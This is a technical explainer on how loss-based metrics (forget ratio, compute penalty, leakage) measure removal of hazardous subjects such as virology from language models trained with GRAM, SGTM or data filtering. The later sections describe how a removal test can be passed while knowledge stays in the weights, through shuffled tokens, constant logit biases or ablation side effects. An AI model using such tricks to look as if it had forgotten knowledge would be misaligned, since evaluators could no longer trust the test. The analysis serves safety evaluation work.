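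A model with a forget ratio of 0.6 has the same average loss on the forget set as the baseline had 60% of the way through training. This does not mean that the model has kept 60% of the baseline's knowledge of virology. At that point, the baseline had been trained on 60% of all the text, including 60% of the virology papers. A filtered model has been trained on all of the general text and none of those papers. It can reach the same loss because it predicts general English better, which offsets its worse predictions about virology. Roland and colleagues describe a ratio of 0 on the forget set as ideal, but no competent model of English could reach 0.

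### Gaps in the conversion

Scaling laws for language models often include a floor, a constant loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Roland and colleagues left it out so that they could convert any positive loss into an equivalent number of training steps, which would be impossible for a loss below the floor. A model that beats the baseline therefore gets a finite ratio above 1.

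Leaving out the floor matters little for small increases. In the example with $\alpha$ at 0.10, a curve with a floor of 1.5 nats and the same slope at the end of training gives a ratio of 0.63 instead of 0.61 for a loss of 2.10. For a loss of 2.50, it gives 0.18 instead of 0.11. This probably overstates the problem, since a curve fitted to the whole run can't be that far from the measurements, but very low ratios depend more on the chosen formula than ratios near 1.

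The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also complicates the comparison. In these experiments it stays constant for most of the run and falls during the last 10%, when loss usually drops noticeably. An ablated model has completed that phase, but the baseline at 60% of its training has not. Dividing by the baseline's value on the same curve should remove most of this difference, because the finished baseline has also completed that phase.

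The error bars are 90% intervals over three training runs of the tested method, and they are too narrow because they leave out error in the baseline. In the example with $\alpha$ at 0.05, an error of 0.01 nats in the baseline's final loss would change every ratio by about 10%. All methods share the baseline, so their ratios would shift together, and a comparison of GRAM with filtering would still hold. But how far a ratio is from 1 is less certain than the published margin suggests. This applies, for example, to GRAM's core ratio on children's stories, published as 0.94 with a margin of 0.03.

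### Compute penalty

Shilov and colleagues convert losses with several finished models instead of the history of one. They trained ordinary models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They estimated the compute $C$ of each run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For each set of test articles, they then fitted

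$$\ell = a\,C^{-b}$$

again without a floor. The compute penalty is the share of the baseline's compute that an ordinary model could do without and still match the tested model's loss:

$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{C(\ell_{\text{model}})}{C_{\text{baseline}}}$$

This is 1 minus a kind of compute ratio. Every point on the curve is a fully trained model, so the falling learning rate is not a problem here, though the models differ in both size and length of training.

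On biology, the compute penalty was 95% for the weak filter, 96% for the strict filter and 99% for SGTM, which leaves 5%, 4% and 1% of the compute. The penalties differ by at most four percentage points, but by this measure, matching the ablated SGTM model's performance on biology takes a fifth of the compute needed to match that of the model trained with the weak filter.

SGTM's figure is also the least certain. Going by the published model sizes and training steps, the smallest of the four models used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute, so SGTM's 1% lies beyond the end of the measured curve. The losses of the two filtered models fall within the curve. SGTM's figure is also rounded, so 99% could mean that anything from 0.5% to 1.5% of the compute is left.

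Shilov and colleagues also caution that the 95% figure doesn't show that filtering is good enough. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might pick up a subject from the few documents a filter misses.

### Leakage

Compute ratio and compute penalty both express a loss as an amount of general training. Shilov and colleagues' third measure, leakage, expresses it as an amount of text on the forgotten subject. Their experiment used English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the forget set. They used leakage to measure how much Spanish the remaining weights had learned when some of the Spanish stories had no label.

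The SGTM study trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's Spanish loss. It then interpolated between the two models with the nearest losses to estimate how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match an ablated SGTM model. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or about 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. The ablated model had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is this equivalent token count divided by the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens, which was about 0.7% in this run.

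A filter that missed the same stories would have a leakage of 100% by definition, because it would leave them in the training data as ordinary text. For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage was between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled.

Leakage is easier to interpret than a compute ratio because the English text is the same for every model and only the amount of Spanish varies. But the measured leakage is probably too low, for two reasons. First, SGTM makes the model somewhat worse in general. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, its English loss was about that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training, so some of its loss on Spanish stories may come from being worse at stories in any language. Second, to keep the comparison across model sizes simple, Shilov and colleagues measured leakage on raw losses, without their usual correction for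 tokens whose probability the ablation has pushed artificially low.

The embeddings have the opposite effect. All text in this experiment updated them, and ablation does not delete them, so anything they learned from labeled Spanish stories counts as leakage from the unlabeled ones.

### Choosing the reference

The filtered model is the natural reference for removal. Ghosal and colleagues likewise define unlearning by how a model would behave if the source had never been in its training data. Other models are easier to obtain, but a comparison with each one measures something somewhat different.

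The easiest reference to obtain is the same model before ablation. Cloud and colleagues used it for Expand, Route, Ablate, reporting how much the forget loss rose when they deleted the added units. This comparison isolates the effect of the deletion, but it can make good removal look poor. SGTM's default version was already so bad at biology before ablation that the deletion had little knowledge left to remove.

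The full-data baseline is the same for every method, so it is a suitable reference for a common scale such as the compute ratio, but it cannot provide a target for the loss on the forget set.

The filtered model provides that target, but it differs from the ablated model in more than its knowledge of the subject. The filtered Wikipedia models were trained on extra general text, which made the weakly filtered one as good at general knowledge as a baseline with 10% more compute, and the strictly filtered one as good as a baseline with 15% more. If an ablated model has a higher biology loss than these models, part of the gap may come from the filtered models' better general ability.

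To remove that difference, Shilov and colleagues picked earlier checkpoints of the filtered runs with a general-knowledge loss close to the ablated model's. These were step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. They used the checkpoints as starting points in a retraining test. The same matching works for losses measured straight after ablation, but an earlier checkpoint has not finished the learning-rate schedule, and two models with equal losses on history and culture may still differ on medicine.

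### How much of a low forget ratio is general weakness?

On children's stories, the model with its LoRA adapters off had a lower forget ratio than filtering, but also a lower core ratio. A rough correction is to divide each method's forget ratio by its core ratio, using Roland and colleagues' results:

| Method | Core | Forget | Forget divided by core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
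| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Separate fully finetuned copies | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.04 |

If general skill carries over proportionally to the forgotten topics, a filtered model with a core ratio of 0.84 would have a forget ratio of about 0.68, almost exactly what the adapters scored. General weakness would then explain all of the adapters' advantage, as well as GRAM's slightly lower forget ratio.

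DEMix ends up above 1, so its ablation was not selective at all. MaxEnt falls short of filtering even before anyone retrains the model.

Proportional carry-over is a crude assumption, and the ratios for filtering, GRAM and the adapters each have a margin of error of about 0.01 to 0.03, so the differences among those three are not meaningful. A direct check would be to measure a filtered model's loss on the forgotten topics at the point in its training where its core ratio was 0.84.

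### When half the labels are missing

Developers can't read billions of documents, so they rely on classifiers to filter them. Shilov and colleagues mention a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

Roland and colleagues also tested missing labels. They trained models with 400 million parameters on general text and the four special subjects, with labels removed from half the data. Filtering and the LoRA adapters treated the unlabeled half as general text, while GRAM switched on and updated the core and every module when training on it. They also had to make the modules much smaller, at 1.25% of the width of the baseline's MLP instead of 10%.

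With all special-subject modules off, the results were:

| Method | Core | Forget |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The adapters also had a forget ratio of 0.85. The difference in core ratio is far too small to explain the gap on the forget set.

At this model size, each special subject had about 20 million tokens. The classifier missed half the virology, so the filtered model trained on roughly 10 million tokens of it and is no longer a clean reference. A developer who used its loss as the target would accept an ablated model that retained about as much virology as a model can learn from 10 million tokens. Researchers can train a second filtered model with perfect labels for an experiment, as Roland and colleagues did, but a developer with such a classifier has no such model to compare with.

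The same pattern appeared in other experiments. When Cloud and colleagues removed labels from some of their forest stories, their method raised the forget loss more than filtering did, but performance on the other stories got somewhat worse. In their Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues varied both how much Spanish the classifier missed and how much English it wrongly flagged. Filtering matched SGTM on Spanish loss only when the classifier missed nothing. SGTM's advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish, although its English loss was higher than filtering's in most cases.

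In a post accompanying their paper, Roland and colleagues list non-random classification errors as an open question. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text. For example, a module trained on research papers might respond only weakly to a poultry farming manual that describes a virus in everyday language.

### Absorption

The proposed explanation for why a model trained on all the virology ends up worse at virology than one trained on half of it is absorption, the effect that Cloud and colleagues saw in their "California" experiment. In their account, training on labeled text creates units in the reserved part of the network that are useful for the subject as a whole. These units are also active when the model reads unlabeled text on that subject, and they already predict much of it correctly. The remaining error is small, so the other weights do not learn the same features.

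DEMix provides some support, because it lacks the middle step of the chain. Its virology expert, for example, is off whenever the model processes a paper without a virology label, so it can't reduce the error on that paper. When Cloud and colleagues tried DEMix with incomplete labels, deleting the forget expert lowered the loss on forest stories. The expert for everything else had trained on much more text, including all the unlabeled forest stories.

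Shilov and colleagues used gradients to look for absorption. They gave new stories, without masking, to an SGTM model trained on perfectly labeled English and Spanish stories, and measured how strongly each story would change the reserved weights and the other weights. Because the two groups differ in size, they divided the length of each group's gradient by the length of its weight vector. Spanish stories would mainly change the reserved weights, and English stories would mainly change the others.

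The evidence is weaker for the shared weights, which matter most because they remain after ablation. English stories changed them only slightly more than Spanish stories did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates, which this measurement does not capture, may matter as well as their size. Their model had also learned from perfect labels, so the experiment shows that the division of labor persists once it exists, but not that it forms while labels are missing. Roland and colleagues also call absorption a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

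### Can a loss be too high?

By definition, removal can at most leave a model as ignorant of a subject as one that never trained on it. If the labels are perfect and an ablated model has a higher forget loss than the filtered model, something other than removal must explain the excess. The ablated model may be weaker in general, or the ablation may have disturbed its outputs on the subject's vocabulary. Shilov and colleagues say they neither expect nor want SGTM to beat a perfect filter. In the Spanish experiment with 1% of the forget text unlabeled, the SGTM model's final Spanish loss was almost the same as the perfectly filtered model's.

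When labels are imperfect, a loss higher than the filtered models' can reflect a real difference in knowledge, because those models have learned some of the subject too. General weakness is not a good explanation for SGTM's lead over the two Wikipedia filters, because its general-knowledge loss was only slightly above the baseline's, too little to account for a fivefold difference on biology. Weakness in neighboring subjects such as medicine doesn't explain the lead either, because the strictly filtered model was weaker than SGTM in those subjects but better at biology.

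That leaves absorption and disturbed outputs. Shilov and colleagues corrected these losses for artificially low token probabilities, which makes disturbed outputs a less likely explanation but does not rule them out. When they repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as the forget set, SGTM again had a higher forget loss than both filters at any given loss on other topics, so the result is not limited to biology.

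### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so the trend with size matters as much as any single ratio. Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the general text with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and added text on the four special subjects equal to 1% of that amount. At each size, they compared GRAM, LoRA adapters and a filtered model with a baseline trained on all the data. Virology was the retain set and the other three subjects were the forget set.

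With all three methods, the forget ratio fell as the models grew, while core performance stayed close to the baseline's. GRAM and the adapters gave results close to the filtered model's at every size. Roland and colleagues suspect that a larger baseline learns more of what can only be learned from data on the special subjects, which an ablated or filtered model of the same size lacks.

The experiment's design may contribute to the trend. Special-subject text was always 1% of the general text, so each subject grew from about 2.4 million tokens at the smallest size to about 250 million at the largest. Filtering therefore removed about 100 times as much text at the largest size as at the smallest. In practice, the number of virology papers does not grow with model size, so the gap might widen more slowly.

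The evidence is also most limited for the largest models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters, so those results have no error bars. Every ratio at a given size uses the same single baseline run as its reference, so chance variation in that run changes them all.

At 5 billion parameters they also changed the procedure for combining batches, but kept the extra share of subject text that had compensated for the old procedure. GRAM's virology ratio jumped above the trend, and they marked their guess at the correct value with a dotted line. The forget ratio is probably more reliable, since it hardly changed when they compared the two procedures at 200 million parameters.

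Shilov and colleagues found a similar trend over a smaller range. As models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, leakage fell at every level of missing labels, even though the fixed number of reserved units made up a shrinking share of the network. They contrast this with research on data poisoning, in which the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed documents on a forbidden subject work the same way, filters would have to become more accurate as models grew.

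Roland and colleagues note in their post that forget ratios are relative to a baseline of the same size, and that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though their ratios are lower. Suppose that a small baseline has a loss of 3.00 on cybersecurity and its filtered version 3.09, while a large baseline has 2.20 and its filtered version 2.35. With $\alpha$ at 0.10 in both cases, the forget ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.52. Yet the large filtered model predicts cybersecurity papers far better than the small baseline that trained on them. The ratio is right for comparing methods of removal, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release also needs to know how good it still is at the subject.

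## What does an average over a topic's text hide?

A model's loss on virology papers is mostly its loss on ordinary English, which a model never trained on virology can also predict. An ablation that removes only virology changes the loss on the relatively few technical tokens, so the average over all tokens changes much less.

The same is true of the children's stories, where filtered models had a forget ratio of 0.78. One opening that Roland and colleagues gave their models, on the topic *A Deadline or Time Limit*, has 28 words about a boy who is excited to light fireworks at a holiday celebration. Only four of them ("only ten minutes left") concern a deadline. GRAM continued the story with a clock ticking down when its deadline module was on, and with the boy's racing heart and his friends lying on the grass, with no one in a hurry, when the module was off. Nearly every word of both continuations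 would fit a story on another topic.

Roland and colleagues conjecture that subject-specific learning matters more in larger models. Researchers could test this by splitting the held-out text into technical terms and ordinary words and comparing the loss of the baseline and filtered models on each. If the conjecture is right, the gap on technical terms should widen as models grow, while the gap on ordinary words stays small.

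### Three ways to add a tenth of a nat

Suppose that a passage of 100 tokens contains ten technical terms, and that an ablation raises its mean loss by 0.1 nats. The total increase is 10 nats, which could be spread over the tokens in very different ways:

| Tokens that change | Increase on each | Factor by which the probability falls | Increase in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten technical terms | 1 nat | 2.7 | 0.1 nats |
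| One technical term | 10 nats | 22,026 | 0.1 nats |
| All 100 tokens | 0.1 nats | 1.1 | 0.1 nats |

If the loss on each of the ten terms rises by 1 nat, the model has lost some knowledge across the whole subject of the passage. A developer would hope for this pattern, though the knowledge may be only partly removed, since a term that used to have a probability of 0.2 still has about 0.07.

If the loss on one of ten terms rises by 10 nats and the other nine are predicted as well as before, the model probably retains most of what it knew about the subject. The probability of that one term falls from 0.2 to 0.000009, which is lower than it would get from a random choice among 50,304 tokens. When this happens to only one term in ten, a developer should suspect that the ablation has disturbed the model's output of that word, although a model may also give a rare word such a low probability because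 it has never come across it.

If loss rises by 0.1 nats on all 100 tokens, including "the" and "of", the model has become slightly worse at English or at the style of research papers, and may not have lost any knowledge of virology.

The loss on core text helps identify this last case, because a general weakness would raise that loss too. But distinguishing damage to ten terms from damage to one requires the losses of individual tokens.

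### Losses on individual tokens

Shilov and colleagues checked whether a few extreme values might explain SGTM's high biology loss. They plotted the distribution of losses over all the tokens in their biology test articles for the ablated SGTM model, the two filtered models and the full-data baseline. The SGTM model had more tokens with moderately high losses than the others did, and no long tail of extreme losses. This looks much more like damage spread across many terms than damage to a single term.

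The plot shows few extremes, but the researchers made it after correcting the losses for artificially low probabilities. After the ablation, they fitted one constant for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount in every context. The ablation may have produced more extremes before this correction.

A distribution also shows only how many tokens have each level of loss, not which tokens changed, so the same shift could come from biological terms or from ordinary words in the same articles. Ordinary words probably don't account for most of the shift, since SGTM's loss on general articles rose only slightly. Comparing each token's loss before and after removal would show which tokens do.

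Roland and colleagues made a very small comparison of this kind, using one short definition each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They colored every token by how far its loss exceeded the baseline's. The virology sentence begins "HSV-1 latency is characterized by expression of one viral RNA" (HSV-1 is a herpes virus, and latency is its dormant state). With the virology module off, loss rose on words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", but hardly changed on function words and general vocabulary. In the cybersecurity sentence, it rose on "attack", "misclassify" and "instances", and in the nuclear physics sentence, on "fission", "scission" and "PES" (potential energy surface). Turning the right module on returned these losses to about the baseline's level. "Expression" and "instances" are everyday words with a technical use, so a researcher could not find all the affected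 tokens with a glossary.

The researchers chose these sentences to illustrate the effect, and definitions contain more terminology than most prose. They also scaled the colors separately for each sentence, so the darkest shade marks a large increase for the filtered model on that sentence. Readers can use the colors to see where the increase falls within a sentence, but not to compare its size between subjects.

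Like filtering, MaxEnt raised the loss on domain terms but not on function words, even though a little retraining mostly reverses the effect of this unlearning method. Losses on individual tokens can reveal an increase that comes from a handful of words or from general weakness. But a broad increase on domain terms could still come from either removal or suppression.

### Facts outside the labeled text

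Facts about viruses appear in many documents that nobody would label as virology. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, with medicine as the subject to remove. One of their examples is an article on hydroponic farming that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. They also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from short passages quoted in those pages.

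Stray facts of this kind affect the reference models in the GRAM experiments. More than four-fifths of the core text for the 800-million-parameter models came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Rathi and Radford trained on the same collection because it contains enough biomedical text for their models to learn some medicine. If only 0.3% of the 13.4 billion tokens that Roland and colleagues took from it were about viruses, the core would contain 40 million tokens about them, as many as the virology set. Their filtered model was never trained on the labeled virology papers, but it was probably trained on a fair amount of other text about viruses. Comparisons between GRAM and filtering are still fair, because both used the same core text. But the gap between the filtered model and the baseline measures only what research papers add to what a model learns from the web.

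Rathi and Radford tested how much stray passages matter by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters after removing medical text from the data, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. At the largest size, an ordinary model needed about one-thirtieth of the compute to match the document-filtered model's medical loss, and less than one seven-thousandth to match the token-filtered model's.

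Part of this difference must be real, because the token-filtered models also gave worse answers to medical questions. But loss is a biased measure here, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge. A token-filtered model is never trained to predict medical words, so its loss on them is bound to be high. The figure of 7,000 also appears to rest on extrapolation. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the smallest model used about 1/870 of the largest one's compute, so the matching loss lies outside the measured range.

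These figures are not comparable with GRAM's forget ratios, because Rathi and Radford also cleaned their test text. They removed non-medical documents from the medical set, then unrelated tokens from the remaining documents. Their medical loss is therefore an average over mostly medical words, whereas GRAM's virology loss includes every "the" and "of".

### Writing style and formatting

Unfamiliar formatting can also raise the loss on a topic, which is why Roland and colleagues put general arXiv papers in the core.

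The control suits cybersecurity best, since all the cybersecurity papers came from arXiv, and it suits nuclear physics fairly well. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, and the core had no matching set of papers from other parts of the life sciences. Gene names, descriptions of cell cultures and the standard wording of biomedical methods sections were probably much more common in the virology set than anywhere else in the training data. Some of the increase in virology loss may therefore come from unfamiliarity with biomedical writing, or from ignorance of biology in general. To find out how much, researchers could measure the same models' loss on Europe PMC papers on a topic such as cardiology.

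The distinction between format and knowledge does not hold for Lisp, because its syntax is both format and a large part of what a programmer has to know.

### A few dangerous facts in a harmless subject

Topic labels are also too broad for this test. Most virology is harmless, and a developer who wants to prevent people from making weapons is worried about a small number of methods. Suppose text about these methods makes up 1% of the tokens in the virology test set, and an ablation raises the loss by 0.3 nats on all the other tokens but doesn't change it on the dangerous 1%. The average then rises by 0.297 nats instead of 0.300, a difference that would be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

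An average can also make a successful removal look like a failure. If a method removed only the knowledge in the dangerous passages, and raised the loss on each of their tokens by 1 nat, the average would rise by only 0.01 nats. In both cases, the developer would need to measure the loss on the dangerous passages separately.

### Damage to neighboring subjects

An average can also hide damage to knowledge that a developer wants to keep. SGTM's compute penalty was about 5% on general knowledge but 38% on subjects related to biology. If Shilov and colleagues had published only the general figure, SGTM would have seemed to have almost no side effects.

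Their general group is also an easy one, because culture, geography and history are far from biology. Physics, mathematics, computing and engineering belong to neither group, so the published penalties do not cover them. The 38% is based on an average over three subjects, so it could hide a severe loss in medicine and almost none in earth science.

The weak filter's penalty on the neighboring subjects was only 7%, although it targeted the same labeled biology articles as SGTM. Absorption is a likely reason for the difference. Most medical articles trained the whole network in the ordinary way, and they resemble biology articles. If the reserved weights absorb unlabeled biology because they already respond to that kind of text, they should also absorb some medicine, and the ablation deletes both. Absorption would then explain both SGTM's tolerance of missing labels and its worse performance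 on medicine.

The neighboring subjects depend on which subject the developer removes. Shilov and colleagues treated history, biography and transportation as the related topics in their experiment on the military and warfare.

GRAM's core ratios could also hide serious damage to a single topic. Suppose immunology made up 1% of the core text in the 800-million-parameter experiment, and switching off the virology module raised the loss on immunology by 0.3 nats. The core loss would rise by only 0.003 nats. If the core loss was 2.5 nats and $\alpha$ was 0.10, the core ratio would still be 0.99.

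The retain set would not reveal this damage either. Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp have little in common with virology, so it should be fairly easy to remove virology and keep the others. Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine, deliberately measured loss on a closely related subject, using biology preprints as an early warning of damage. In models with 521 million parameters, they varied how much text the filters removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. At any given medical loss, filtering by token left a lower biology loss than filtering by document. Token filtering still did some harm, since those models scored slightly lower on biology questions.

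### Entangled subjects

No way of measuring loss will separate two subjects that depend on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work: if an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. The overlap may not be visible in the text. Rathi and Radford point out that some training examples improve a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of it.

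One result from the GRAM experiment with missing labels suggests that training on the special subjects also helps with general text. The model filtered with half the labels missing had a core ratio of 0.99. A model filtered with perfect labels, which therefore saw none of the special-subject text, had a core ratio of only 0.92. Roland and colleagues think this is probably because learning on one kind of text carries over to another. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the four special subjects made up about 1% of the data.

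Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, give entanglement a mathematical definition. For a set $A$ of tokens in the forget text, the "retain conflict" is

$$\kappa(A) = \min_{\theta}\left[R(\theta) - R^{*} + \sum_{i \in A}\left(\ell_f^{\,i}(\theta) - \ell_f^{\min}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $R$ is the total loss on the retain text, and $R^{*}$ is its lowest possible value. The forget loss $\ell_f^{\,i}$ is low when the model gives token $i$ a low probability, and $\ell_f^{\min}$ is its lowest possible value. If the conflict is close to zero, some setting of the weights makes the model bad at predicting these tokens and as good as possible at predicting the retain text.

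The word "the" in a virology paper has a high conflict, because a model that cannot predict it will be bad at English. If the retain set consists of history and geography, "capsid" has a low conflict. Adding immunology papers to the retain set would raise the conflict of "capsid", because those papers use the word too. By this definition, entanglement depends on what the developer wants to keep as well as on what they want to remove.

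Yüce and colleagues prove that their method would find the right tokens if every token belonged either to the forgotten subject or to the general structure of the language. They concede that natural language may fit this division only approximately.

### Weighting the tokens that matter

One way to reduce the influence of ordinary words is to give each token a weight $w_t$ and compute

$$L_w = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

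where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. In the earlier passage of 100 tokens, suppose that the technical terms have a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0. When all ten terms get 1 nat worse, the weighted loss rises by 1 nat instead of 0.1. When all 100 tokens get 0.1 nats worse, it still rises by only 0.1, so general weakness no longer looks like lost knowledge. But when one term gets 10 nats worse, the weighted loss also rises by 1 nat. To detect that case, researchers could add the median increase over the ten terms, which is 1 nat if they all change equally and zero if only one changes.

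The hard part is choosing the weights. Rathi and Radford used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break down an existing language model's internal activity into features, and kept 600 that related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a token that already counted. The second rule lets them label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just its last word. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, since running the large model over all the training text would have taken too much compute.

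Unlearning research has produced other ways to select tokens, though mainly to decide which ones to train on. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives more weight to tokens where the model's predictions have high entropy, meaning it spreads probability over many possible words. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) ranks tokens by a combined importance score, then either applies unlearning to only the highest-scoring tokens or weights every token by its score.

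Yüce and colleagues compared several such scores with known labels on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. They measured how often each score ranked a token that carried a fact above one that did not, so guessing would give 50%. Entropy reached about 67%, and their own score, which the model learns during unlearning, reached 75%. A loss weighted by any of these scores would therefore include many ordinary words and miss some of the facts.

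Even perfect labels did not guarantee forgetting. In another experiment, Yüce and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to raise its loss on exactly the tokens marked by the correct labels. They then asked about each fact in several wordings, had another language model grade the answers, and counted the worst result for each fact. On a scale where 100 would mean complete forgetting with no harm to other knowledge, the model scored 39.5. A method that used no token labels, but trained less strongly on a token as its probability fell, scored 41.5. Combining that method with the correct labels scored 86.2. These are single runs on invented biographies, but the differences are large.

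The same study shows how a measure tied to particular wording can mislead. A method that targeted nouns scored almost as well as the researchers' own on an automatic measure, 0.712 against 0.717, but only 35.4 against 78.1 when they asked about the facts in different words. Per-topic loss is less prone to this problem because held-out papers state the same facts in many ways. But it averages over those ways, so a model could fail on most of them and still produce the fact when it is worded in a particular way. Researchers could check for this by grouping test sentences by the fact they express and looking at the lowest loss in each group.

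## How can the loss rise while the knowledge stays in the model?

An ablation can raise the loss on virology, and only on virology, and spread the increase over all the right technical terms, while the remaining weights still contain the knowledge. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The loss depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of the test text.
2. Very different weights can produce the same probabilities, including weights with and without knowledge of the subject.
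3. A high loss therefore does not settle what the weights contain.

The probabilities are the only quantities in the formula for loss that come from the model, so two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if only one of them contains the knowledge. GRAM provides an example. When Roland and colleagues switch off the virology module of their 800-million-parameter model, they multiply the module's output by 0. Deleting the module's 49 million weights from the file as well would leave every output of the model, and therefore every loss, unchanged. Yet only the original file contains everything the module learned about virology.

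A low loss on held-out virology text is good evidence of knowledge, because the predictions have to come from the weights, but a high loss does not show that the knowledge is gone. The weights may still contain it while something prevents it from affecting the output. How likely that is depends on how the developer raised the loss.

### Shuffled words

Suppose that someone takes the full-data baseline and adds one step after its output. A fixed list, drawn up at random, assigns every token in the vocabulary to another token, and the step moves the probabilities accordingly. If the list assigns "capsid" to "teapot", then "teapot" receives the probability that "capsid" used to have. Writing $\pi$ for the list, the new model is

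$$p'(\pi(w) \mid \text{context}) = p(w \mid \text{context})$$

The loss on each token of the test text now depends on the probability that the baseline gave to some unrelated word. Averaged over all possible lists for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the loss at any position is

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{w} -\ln p(w \mid \text{context}) \;\geq\; \ln V$$

The two sides are equal only if the baseline gave every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, $\ln V$ is 10.8 nats, which is the loss from guessing uniformly. A shuffled model will therefore usually have a higher loss than a model that has learned nothing.

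Applying the list in reverse restores every probability, and the loss returns exactly to its old value. Someone who had never read about viruses could have written the list, so the knowledge of virology can't have come from it and must have been in the weights the whole time.

The three-set test would catch this shuffle, since the loss would rise sharply on every topic. But a smaller shuffle that exchanges only virology's technical terms with one another ("capsid" with "virion", for example) would pass. The loss on core and retain text would hardly change, because those words are rare there. The virology loss would rise on the technical terms, as it does in a filtered model. If the increase were suspiciously large, mixing the old and the shuffled probabilities in the right proportion would bring it down to the filtered model's level. No developer would do this by accident, but it means that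 a model that has lost no knowledge could get an ideal result on the test.

### A constant bias

An ablation could more plausibly cause a milder version of the same problem. A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns these scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

If something lowers one word's logit by a constant $c$ and leaves the others alone, the word's probability falls from $p$ to

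$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-c}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-c}}$$

If "capsid" has a probability of 0.2 and its logit falls by 5, its probability drops to 0.0017 and its loss rises from 1.6 to 6.4 nats. Adding 5 to the logit reverses both changes.

A single constant is enough because the shift divides the word's odds by the same factor, about 148, in every context. Suppose the odds of "capsid" were 1 to 4 after a phrase about the shell of a virus and 1 to 1,000,000 after a phrase about making tea. The shift lowers them to about 1 to 594 and 1 to 148 million, but they are still 250,000 times higher after the phrase about viruses. The model's knowledge of the word lies in that difference between contexts, which the shift doesn't change. A model that had never learned what a capsid is would give the word similar odds in both contexts, and no constant could make them differ.

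An ablation produces a shift like this if the deleted weights had been adding a steady amount to some words' logits. The correction that Shilov and colleagues apply to SGTM's losses addresses exactly this case. They fit its constants (one bias per token) by minimizing

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

With this weighting, biases that lower the forget loss by one nat are worthwhile only if they raise the retain loss by less than 0.01 nats. The biases are fitted on text from both sets for every model, including the filtered models, which never trained on the forget set. Every model therefore learns how common each word is in biology articles, so any remaining gap must have a cause other than poorly fitted biases.

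The correction can't reverse the shuffle, because no single constant is right for a word in every context. It also can't repair a shift that occurs only in some contexts. If the ablation made "expression" less likely only in biological text, a bias large enough to compensate would worsen the model's predictions of that word everywhere else, so the heavy weight on the retain loss would rule it out.

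This correction is not standard, either. Shilov and colleagues leave it out of their leakage figures, and the GRAM paper doesn't describe one. GRAM's forget loss is close to that of the filtered models, which is evidence against a large artificial increase. However, two errors could cancel, because virology knowledge left in the core would lower the loss while depressed logits would raise it. Researchers could check this with little effort by fitting biases to GRAM and to the filtered models. If GRAM's forget loss then fell more than theirs, part of its increase was artificial.

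### Damage from the ablation itself

Ablation can also raise the loss by disrupting the layers after the module. Suppose a unit in a late layer raises the score of "capsid" whenever a certain number exceeds 4. The core contributes 2 to this number when the text is about viral shells and 0 otherwise. The module contributes 3 on every text.

| | Module on | Module output set to 0 | Module output set to its average |
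|---|---|---|---|
| Text about viral shells | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Other text | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unit responds to viral shells? | Yes | No | Yes |

With the module off, the unit never responds and the loss on "capsid" rises. But the module contained no information about viruses. The core distinguishes the two kinds of text whether the module is on or off.

GRAM's core-robustness sweep showed that real networks can come to depend on a module in this way. Always training the core with a module on ($p_{\text{cr}} = 1$) cut the ablated core ratio to 0.79. The forget ratio improved from 0.77 at $p_{\text{cr}} = 0$ to 0.71 at $p_{\text{cr}} = 1$, so a developer who looked only at the forget ratio would choose the setting that did the most damage to the ablated core.

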